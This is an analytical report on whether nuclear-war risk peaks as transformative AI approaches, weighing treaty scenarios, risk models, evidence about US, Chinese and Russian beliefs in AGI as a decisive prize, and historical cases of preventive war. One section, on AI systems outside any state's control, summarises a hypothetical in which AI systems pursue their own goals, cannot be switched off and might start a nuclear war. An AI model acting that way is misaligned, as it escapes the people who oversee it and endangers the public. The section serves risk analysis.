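The Corked Bottle begins with an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Alarmed governments sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and allows international monitoring of data centres. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue developing AGI. Because inspections are patchy, each watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth.

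The treaty leaves nuclear arsenals and the ability to retaliate intact, but each country still has a motive to attack, since the other might suddenly abandon the treaty with a large lead. Pavel and colleagues describe this as stable for the time being but always close to disaster. Like a standoff under MAIM, the treaty would prolong the approach, perhaps for decades, so a lower yearly risk might not mean a lower total risk.

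Shared control after arrival could reduce risk more reliably. Cotton-Barratt suggests that an AI system might become the enforcing authority that the states in Fearon's model lack, if all sides trusted it to judge disputes and gave it enough power to impose its rulings. He thinks states are a long way from trusting AI this much. If they ever did, the technology's arrival would lower risk, as the case for a peak requires. But an AI system strong enough to restrain a great power would have something close to a decisive advantage, so every state would need to be sure that no rival could secretly control it.

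Today's diplomacy is far from such an arrangement. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that prospects for US–China diplomacy on AI have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes that the risk of conflict could rise if either country achieves AGI, but that AGI could also give both reasons to cooperate.

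### AI systems outside any state's control

In The AGI Coup, companies rush AI systems into use and armed forces come to depend on them. The systems then work together towards their own goals, and people cannot switch them off because society relies on them too heavily. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how such a takeover would happen.

A takeover is a serious possibility mainly if AI leads to autonomous systems that may escape human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes this expectation as one of three common views of AI. The others are that AI is overhyped and that it is a powerful but normal technology like steam or electricity.

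Nuclear deterrence would not restrain such systems in the usual way, because an AI with copies in data centres on several continents has no cities to lose. States would still have warheads at first, but they might doubt that they controlled their launch systems. A war between states could begin if one government bombed data centres in another country to stop the AI, or blamed a rival for something the AI had done. Cotton-Barratt also mentions that misaligned AI systems might start a nuclear war deliberately, but he does not analyse this possibility.

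Other effects could reduce the risk of war. AI systems that depended on power stations and chip factories would have a reason to prevent a nuclear war, and frightened governments might unite against a common threat. It is very hard to judge which effects would be stronger. Once AI systems controlled the weapons, the risk would depend mostly on the systems' goals.

### Whether risk falls after a dangerous stage

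Some writers think humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous stage and will be much safer if it survives. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit its use and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Toby Ord took up Sagan's argument that the problem is a lack of wisdom rather than an excess of technology. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the related idea that people today live at an especially influential time.

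These writers were mainly worried about human extinction. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity. Cotton-Barratt thinks a nuclear war would kill far fewer people than either and would leave most technological knowledge intact. He expects the surviving powers to be more fearful and hostile, and to have stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI. On this view, a nuclear war during the approach might interrupt the AI race without ending it.

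In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether risk will fall at all. People who think it is high today usually blame technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests risk will rise. Anyone who expects a lasting fall therefore needs a separate argument.

In Thorstad's model, the chance of catastrophe is r in each of N dangerous centuries and then drops to a lower level. The chance of getting through the dangerous period is (1 − r)^N. If r is 20%, that chance is 64% over two centuries but only about 11% over ten. Thorstad finds that reducing risk today could have astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterward is very low.

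For nuclear risk to peak during the approach to transformative AI, yearly risk only has to be lower afterward. A fall from 2% to 1% would be enough, although a yearly risk of 1% would still make nuclear war more likely than not over the following century.

Thorstad's objections to specific arguments that risk will fall apply differently to nuclear war. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad replies that uniting all countries would make reducing risk at most about twenty times as important to a government, since the largest countries already contain more than a twentieth of the world's people. But for nuclear war, the main benefit of unity is that great powers under one government would have much less reason to fight each other, which this reply doesn't address. Patience also matters less, because a nuclear war would kill today's voters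 as well as later generations. Thorstad's complaint that these hopes lack detail still applies, since it is unclear how states in an AI race would come to unite.

An economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who proposed it in 2020, before his work on superintelligence. In his model, risk at time t is

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β)

where C is the output of ordinary goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people grow richer, more goods matter less to them and survival matters more, so a society that used its resources well would shift workers from making goods to improving safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk first rises and then falls towards zero.

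Thorstad doubts that consumption is the main source of risk, since most people who worry about human extinction blame technology. He also doubts that societies would use their resources well, because each country would prefer that others pay for safety. Safety measures can also be dangerous. For example, technology that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one towards it.

The point about dangerous safety measures applies especially to nuclear war. Tracking a rival's submarines or building missile defences might make one state feel safer by weakening the other's ability to retaliate, so both could spend more on safety and end up less safe. Quieter submarines and more reliable communications avoid this problem. The effect of greater wealth on the risk of nuclear war therefore depends on which safety measures states buy.

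Bostrom suggested that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage its risks. Thorstad sets this argument aside because he thinks it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. A dominant state or a trusted AI arbiter could be that entity, but other states would have to accept its power or lose the ability to resist it.

The view that danger peaks after arrival assumes that governments will stay fairly calm during the approach. If they don't, the most dangerous years might come earlier. The case for a peak during the approach similarly assumes that risk will fall afterwards. Yearly risk could triple during the approach without peaking there if equally matched rivals kept inventing weapons that threatened each other's arsenals. Someone who is 80% confident that risk will rise during the approach, and who thinks there is then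 a 50% chance that it will fall after arrival, should be only 40% confident that it will peak during the approach.

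## Whether governments treat AGI as a decisive prize

A war to stop a rival's AI could start only if some government came to fear that AI enough. The case for a peak in nuclear risk therefore depends on what leaders actually conclude from the prospect of superintelligence, rather than on what analysts have argued at length that they should conclude. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of public evidence of what US leaders thought, less for China and very little for the other nuclear-armed states.

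### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

Leaders can hold three separate beliefs about AI. The first is that it will make economies richer and armed forces stronger, the second is that AGI is near, perhaps a few years away, and the third is that the first state to get AGI will be able to dominate the rest for good. Many people who talk about an AI race hold only the first belief. Preventive war makes sense only to leaders who think being first is decisive, and it becomes urgent only if they also think AGI is near.

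People can expect AGI soon without seeing it as a prize. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She feared that people would lose control of the technology, whichever country built it. A government that shared her view would want to stop its own laboratories first, though it might also want to stop a careless rival's.

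Governments can also race for reasons unrelated to a decisive lead. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, distinguishes five contests between nations: to develop AGI, to use AI in military and intelligence work, to spread it through the economy, to dominate the global market for AI technology, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. A state can try hard to win the other four while doubting that the AGI contest has a definite end. Jackson expects even a clear winner to gain the benefits over many years, with accidents reducing them. A government that agreed with him would want to be ahead, but would not expect to lose its independence by finishing a year behind.

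It also matters which government believes AGI is a decisive prize. The state that is behind has the reason to attack, and most analysts think the United States is ahead, so beliefs in Beijing and Moscow bear most directly on preventive war. American beliefs matter because they shape American actions, which rivals study for signs of American intentions.

### What a convinced government would do

Governments can talk about winning the AGI race without acting on it, so their conduct is better evidence of what they believe. The table lists five kinds of conduct to expect from a government that thought AGI was near and decisive, along with other motives that could explain each.

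| Conduct | Why a convinced government would do it | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|
| Take control of the leading laboratories | Private companies would otherwise hold the power to dominate other states | Fear of accidents; military demand |
| Impose secrecy on research | A thief could wipe out the lead | Ordinary protection against spies |
| Stop selling advanced chips to rivals | Rivals need the chips to catch up | Slowing rivals' ordinary weapons programmes |
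| Harden data centres | Rivals may attack them | Crime and terrorism |
| Warn rivals off | A rival's success would be ruinous | Bargaining over trade or arms |

A government that saw AGI as a decisive prize but was behind its rival in developing it would buy, smuggle or copy as many advanced chips as it could, start a crash AGI programme, and protect its nuclear forces against the weapons it expected its rival to build.

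A government's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches, because it usually gives up more by acting than by speaking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that a government thinks AGI is near and decisive. If convinced governments talk of a race 90% of the time and unconvinced ones 60% of the time, hearing such talk raises the estimate only to about 27%. Suppose instead that the observer sees the government let its main rival buy advanced chips. If a convinced government would do this 10% of the time and an unconvinced one 60%, the estimate falls from 20% to 4%. An observer who sees both, and treats them as independent pieces of evidence, ends at about 6%. In this example, one such action outweighs several speeches.

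The test can miss leaders who believe AGI is a decisive prize. Courts, legislatures or wealthy companies may prevent them from acting on that belief. Leaders may also act in secret, and a well-hidden programme would look much like indifference from outside.

### What American officials have said

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the closest any official American body has come to treating AGI as a decisive prize. But the commission only advises Congress and does not run the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

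The closest thing the government has set up since is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort, under the Secretary of Energy, to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI system for research. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump declared that America is "in a race for global technology dominance". Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by ExecutiveGov, compared the mission with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings.

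The mission's funding is much smaller than the Manhattan Project's was, relative to the economy. The White House says it has announced more than $5 billion for the mission, according to *Белый дом*, a report on the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion when the American economy produced a little over $200 billion a year, so a programme of the same relative size would now cost roughly $250 billion. However, American companies already spend far more on AI than the government does, and officials who thought AGI was decisive might leave the work to them. The mission's purpose is a stronger reason to doubt the comparison, because it aims to speed up research in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing rather than to build AGI.

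Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contains more than 90 federal measures. It calls for removing regulations, building data centres and power supplies, and getting other countries to use American chips, models and software. It also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a sensible way to win customers, but it would be a strange policy for a government that saw AI as a decisive weapon, though the government could reverse it once models became more dangerous.

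The tone became slightly more cautious in 2026. In a June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump again refused to burden the industry with regulation but accepted that advanced AI raises new national security questions which agencies must handle together. In September he proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Taken literally, this means being first is decisive, but he did not say what the winner would get. The money to be made from AI seems to interest him at least as much as strategic advantage. In a November post quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), he promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by welcoming the technology.

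American officials' use of the word "superintelligence" is also no longer useful evidence of what they believe. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which defines the new term as covering the same systems as the old one. It attributes the change to public hostility to AI, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. An official report on "Super Intelligence" may now be about an ordinary AI system, such as one that sorts tax forms, and a foreign analyst who did not know about the order could easily conclude that Washington was preparing for much more powerful AI.

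### What the United States has done

The government has not taken control of the laboratories. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, especially where they might help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and will stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor will each check that this monitoring works. A board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

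Trump called the accord morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Under the accord, the companies still decide what to train, whom to hire, what to publish and whom to sell to. Its text covers accidents and misuse and does not mention keeping a lead over China.

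The accord has since gained deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to write their own minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have their board committees review their compliance.

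On 4 October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate the government's AI efforts and keep America ahead. The intelligence chief would be a natural choice for a government that thought AGI was decisive, but the rest of the arrangement looks more like a committee for managing a large new industry than the staff of a secret weapons project. The force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the Pentagon's technology chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

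Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Secrecy like that around the atomic bomb would mean classifying research, vetting scientists and forbidding publication. There are some signs of tighter security, though any government protects valuable industries from foreign spies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that in November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

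Chip sales are the clearest evidence that the US government is not convinced AGI is a decisive prize. The Biden administration began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

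Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In Jackson's terms, the administration was giving up some of its lead in the AGI contest to do better in the contest for the global market. That trade makes sense if AI will be one large industry among several, but it makes little sense if a rival's AGI could end American independence.

The government was also careless with its own experts. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff.

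The other two kinds of conduct are mostly absent. The Action Plan includes high-security data centres for military and intelligence users, which is much narrower than protecting the commercial sites where companies train their best models. The United States has not publicly threatened to attack a rival's AI projects, and has instead opened a dialogue with China on AI that includes a channel for reporting incidents.

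Advice to the government is also less certain than the government's slogans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a RAND paper on how the United States should secure an advantage on an uncertain path to superintelligence. The paper recommends keeping every option open, because nobody knows how the next stage of AI will unfold. It also calls for better information about AI projects at home and abroad, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans. A careful government would prepare this way if it thought AGI might be decisive but was not sure.

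### China: a race for AGI or a push for adoption?

People who think China is racing for AGI can point to official and corporate statements. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said his company was working towards superintelligence.

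These statements show ambition, but the most detailed state plans are about using AI. In its "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the State Council set a target for the latest smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The areas it plans to transform include science, industry, consumer services, welfare and public administration. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. A government with these priorities expects the gains to go to whichever country uses AI most widely, which is nearly the opposite of believing that reaching AGI first is decisive.

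Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Rendall and colleagues agree that, "at any rate in public", China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They think some Americans sincerely believe the story while others may be inflating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and gain from policies that favour competition.

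Many American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Encouraged by air force officers who wanted more missiles, they believed that the Soviet Union had opened a large lead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. The belief still helped produce a large American build-up, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the story of an AI race could have a similar effect by persuading China that it has to join one.

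One objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is that it comes from a government that conceals much of its military planning. China's armed forces have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, and the country's 2019 defence white paper says war is moving in that direction. This writing is mainly about drones, faster decisions and better use of data, so it is evidence that Chinese officers think AI matters, but weak evidence that they see AGI as a decisive prize. Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the program with which Google DeepMind beat the best human Go players, are more revealing. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), the analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If they still think this way, the American government's loose control over its laboratories will reassure them less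 than it should.

China's conduct gives a mixed result, as the table shows.

| Conduct | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Control of laboratories | Voluntary accord; government buys from companies | Companies compete, though the party can direct them |
| Secrecy | More protection against spies; open-weight models encouraged | Companies publish many leading models; officials have advised some AI leaders against travelling to the United States |
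| Chips | Controls since 2022, later loosened | Regulators have discouraged some purchases from Nvidia |
| Data centres | Special protection mainly for government users | A programme to build inland, apparently for cheap power and land |
| Warnings | No public threat against AI projects | No public threat against AI projects |

Chip policy is again the strongest evidence. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips Nvidia had designed for China, because they wanted the country to develop its own. A government that expected a rival to get a decisive weapon within two or three years would want every chip it could get. Discouraging purchases makes sense if officials expect the contest to last for decades, but also if they worry that American chips contain hidden controls.

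State spending also points towards a long contest. In early 2025 China announced a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and then a venture fund intended to attract nearly a trillion yuan over twenty years for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields.

China's growing nuclear arsenal is weak evidence of fear about AI, because the expansion was well under way before most governments had heard of large language models, and American missile defences and conventional weapons are enough to explain it.

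Delaney's 70% estimate that China would fear an American monopoly on superintelligence can be consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's view because it is mostly a forecast. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow greatly in the coming years as AI improves and its practical effects become obvious. He also thinks the Chinese establishment may continue to find it hard to take speculation about a decisive strategic advantage seriously. Chinese leaders may also hope to keep up by copying American models, and a government that expects to catch up in a few months has little reason to think that being first is decisive.

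### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Vladimir Putin made the bluntest statement that being first is decisive when he told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. The remark is nine years old and came before today's language models, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. Russia has not followed it with an AI programme anywhere near the size of America's or China's.

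Beyond that remark, there is little public evidence about Russian beliefs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Delaney, infer from Russia's interests that it might sabotage American projects, but this does not show that anyone in the Kremlin reasons this way.

Britain and France are American allies, so even if they thought AGI was decisive, an American lead would alarm them less. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, which shows concern about misuse and accidents. There is hardly any public evidence on whether India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea see AGI as decisive, and the literature on AI and preventive war rarely discusses them. North Korea may be the most important gap, because a rival could destroy its small arsenal more easily than Russia's, and its leaders would have good reason to fear better American sensors long before anyone built superintelligence.

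### How far each government is from the belief

The table gives a judgement for late 2026. A blank public record is weaker evidence about China, Russia and North Korea than it would be about the United States, where officials leak information and legislators ask questions.

| Government | AI matters | AGI is near | Being first is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, openly | Some officials and legislators think so | A commission and some slogans imply it; most conduct points the other way |
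| China | Yes, in state plans since 2017 | Some company leaders talk this way; state plans do not rely on it | Little public sign, but a private view is possible |
| Russia | Yes | No clear evidence | Putin's 2017 remark, without matching conduct |
| Other nuclear-armed states | Yes, to varying degrees | Little evidence | Little evidence |

Trump's remarks suggest that the approach to transformative AI may already have begun, at least in Washington, without the fear that is supposed to make it dangerous. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from iDNES.cz, recalls that when he announced the Super Intelligence Force, he said many people expect AI to affect humanity more than the industrial revolution did. That is nearly the definition of transformative AI. He concludes that nobody should slow its development, and he has not treated it as a weapon that one country must keep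 from all the others.

Patell and Guest make it possible to say more precisely how far a rival is from wanting to attack. A rival may doubt that AI can give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Let d be the rival's estimate of the chance that such an advantage is possible, t the chance that the United States will get it if so, and u the chance that it would then use it to dominate. The chance of domination in the earlier formula is then

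q = d × t × u

A Chinese leader who put d at 0.5, t at 0.4 and u at 0.5 would think domination 10% likely. Under the earlier illustrative figures, leaders would order a missile strike on data centres only above 60% and a malware attack only above 15%, so this leader would order neither. To reach 60%, the three estimates, if equal, would each have to be about 0.84, so the leader would need to be fairly confident in all three. Estimates of about 0.53 each would be enough to justify malware. If d and t both rose to 0.8 while u stayed at 0.5, q would be 32%, well above the threshold for malware but far below the one for missiles. Patell and Guest add that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary, which would lower q further.

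### What could change their minds

The estimate d would rise most clearly if AI visibly threatened nuclear forces, for example by tracking submarines or breaking the encryption that protects launch orders. Governments are already watching for threats to encryption. At the December meeting on the accord, the White House repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. The statement suggests that American officials see no sudden shift in power so far, although a worried government would probably offer the same reassurance.

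The estimate of t would rise if AI systems began doing most AI research and the American lead visibly widened. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice. But influential Chinese sceptics of language models could be slow to accept what they saw. If so, China's leaders might go from unconcerned to alarmed within a few months, leaving little time to consider alternatives to force.

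The estimate of u depends mostly on what the United States says and does, including what it does for domestic reasons. Patell and Guest point out that a country's intentions can change when its leaders do, and that rivals may expect anyone who gets overwhelming power to become more aggressive. A promise from one president would therefore reassure Beijing only a little. A government that renames all AI "Super Intelligence", puts its intelligence chief in charge of it and talks of winning gives a suspicious observer many reasons to think it sees AI as a decisive prize, even if its motives are mainly commercial.

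Governments' beliefs about whether AGI is a decisive prize can change quickly. Delaney observes that the logic of mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, but within about thirty years it was a foundation of American strategy. An intelligence failure or a new leader persuaded by the arguments for racing could bring a faster change.

A government's conduct would also affect the states watching it. If the United States took over its AI laboratories, classified their research, cut off all chip sales and moved its data centres underground, Chinese analysts would reasonably infer that Washington thought AGI was near and decisive, and they might conclude that Washington was right. American officials could take each of these steps for defensive reasons, such as preventing theft or accidents, and still do more to persuade Beijing than speeches about winning would.

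## Whether states have attacked rivals to stop a shift in power

A government that came to see a rival's AI as decisive would have to choose whether to attack first, as others have over nuclear weapons. Since 1945, several governments have considered attacking a rival they believed would soon have a weapon that transformed the balance of power. Some did attack, but only rivals that had no nuclear weapons. When the rival was nuclear-armed, leaders discussed force, threatened it and sometimes took serious risks, but none openly attacked the rival's weapons programme to stop it from growing stronger.

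### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and its leaders knew the monopoly would end but misjudged when. In 1949 CIA analysts thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. Espionage had helped the Soviet program. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security.

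In April 1950 President Truman's planners wrote NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious harm. They advised against a preventive war because bombing would probably not force a surrender, the Soviet army could still overrun western Europe, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That summer the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans become "aggressors for peace", and General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. The administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

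President Eisenhower reopened the question in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. He asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. In 1954 a military planning group proposed provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. Eisenhower decided against it. He thought victory would leave the United States responsible for ruined territory from the Elbe to the Pacific, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

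The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union early in the Cold War is strong evidence of restraint, because American leaders had a large nuclear lead, a forecast of when it would shrink and officers who wanted to use it. But the leaders also thought they could live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union by deterring it.

### China, before and after its first bomb

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Kennedy's options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

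Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that China could rebuild within a few years. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed to let the test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium weapon, but the device used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have delayed the test.

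The Soviet Union considered using force against China in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on their border that March, and Soviet leaders faced a hostile neighbour with a small nuclear arsenal that was likely to grow. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. President Nixon had already told his advisers that the United States could not let the Soviet Union crush China. In September the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began in October.

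Fuhrmann thinks Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an attack, though other historians suspect they were mainly trying to frighten China into negotiating. If so, the threat worked, but it was risky. In October Chinese leaders left Beijing and put their forces on alert because they feared a surprise attack. A threat of preventive war, even a bluff, can therefore create the conditions for a preemptive one.

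### Cuba and the cost of a small shift

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the missiles barely changed the military balance, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they changed it a great deal. Kennedy had also publicly warned Khrushchev against sending such weapons, so accepting them would have damaged his credibility.

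During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. But the general who would have commanded the strikes told Kennedy that they would probably destroy only about 90% of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev without killing any Soviet soldiers and gave him time to back down. He later put the odds of war at somewhere between one in three and even. American planners did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion.

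Kennedy risked war over a fairly modest shift in power. But he rejected a strike that could have left some missiles intact, even though the targets were in Cuba rather than the Soviet Union. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Bombing data centres in the United States or China would be a bigger step than anything Kennedy seriously considered.

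### Soviet fear of missile defence in the 1980s

The closest precedent for fear of a rival's AI may be the Soviet reaction to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He announced it in March 1983, long before anyone knew whether it could work. He called it defensive, but the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to disarm his country. The Soviet Union was behind in the technology and had reason to fear it could not catch up.

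Soviet leaders considered building a shield similar to the planned American missile shield, overwhelming the American one with extra warheads and decoys, or limiting it by treaty. Soviet scientists advised that countermeasures would cost much less than the shield. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, Mikhail Gorbachev refused to agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States confined its shield research to the laboratory, but within months he stopped requiring this for a treaty on medium-range missiles. There is no public evidence that Soviet leaders planned to attack the United States to stop the shield.

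Soviet leaders nevertheless worried about an American attack in the early 1980s. From 1981, Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of one. In November 1983, the Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated the use of nuclear weapons. Historians dispute how close this came to war. The alert had more to do with American missiles and general hostility than with the planned American missile shield, but it shows how a frightened government might misread a rival's routine activity.

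Reagan's proposed missile shield progressed slowly enough for Soviet scientists to study it and for Gorbachev to conclude that he could tolerate it. Leaders facing a fast AI takeoff might not have years to calm down.

### Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq, in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would build several nuclear bombs and use them to destroy Israel. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was still fighting Iran and could do little in return. Israel had approached Iran in 1977 about a joint attack on Iraq's nuclear sites, and Iranian jets had slightly damaged the reactor in 1980, after Iraq invaded Iran.

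The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, was monitoring the reactor, which was officially for peaceful use only. Fuhrmann argues that inspections did not reassure Israel because Iraq and Israel had fought each other and Saddam had made hostile statements. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the raid turned a hesitant Iraqi nuclear effort into a larger, secret one.

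In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor built with North Korean help. Bush expected the mission to be easy but thought that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September, before it had begun operating. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate, and few governments complained. Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to respond.

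### Iran, 2025 to 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile factories, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz eight days later. American forces had already bombed Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 and 1993, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* calls Donald Trump the first American president to attack another country's nuclear programme.

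The IAEA estimated that the June strikes had delayed Iran by only a few months. On 28 February 2026, while negotiations were still under way, the United States and Israel launched a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reports that Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats", and that his envoy claimed Iran was probably a week from having material for a bomb, a claim independent experts disputed. But Time's *The U.S. and Israeli War With Iran, Explained* reports that American officials privately told Congress that intelligence did not show Iran preparing to strike first. In the terms used here, the war was preventive, although the president described it as preemptive.

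The second attack went well beyond the nuclear programme. Reuters' *IAEA Disputes Iran Claim Nuclear Site Was Struck* (2026) reports that two days into the war, the IAEA had seen no sign of damage to nuclear sites, though Iran said Natanz had been attacked. Iran fired on American bases in five Arab states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. A ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June halted the heaviest fighting, but both sides have carried out strikes since. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its attacks once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

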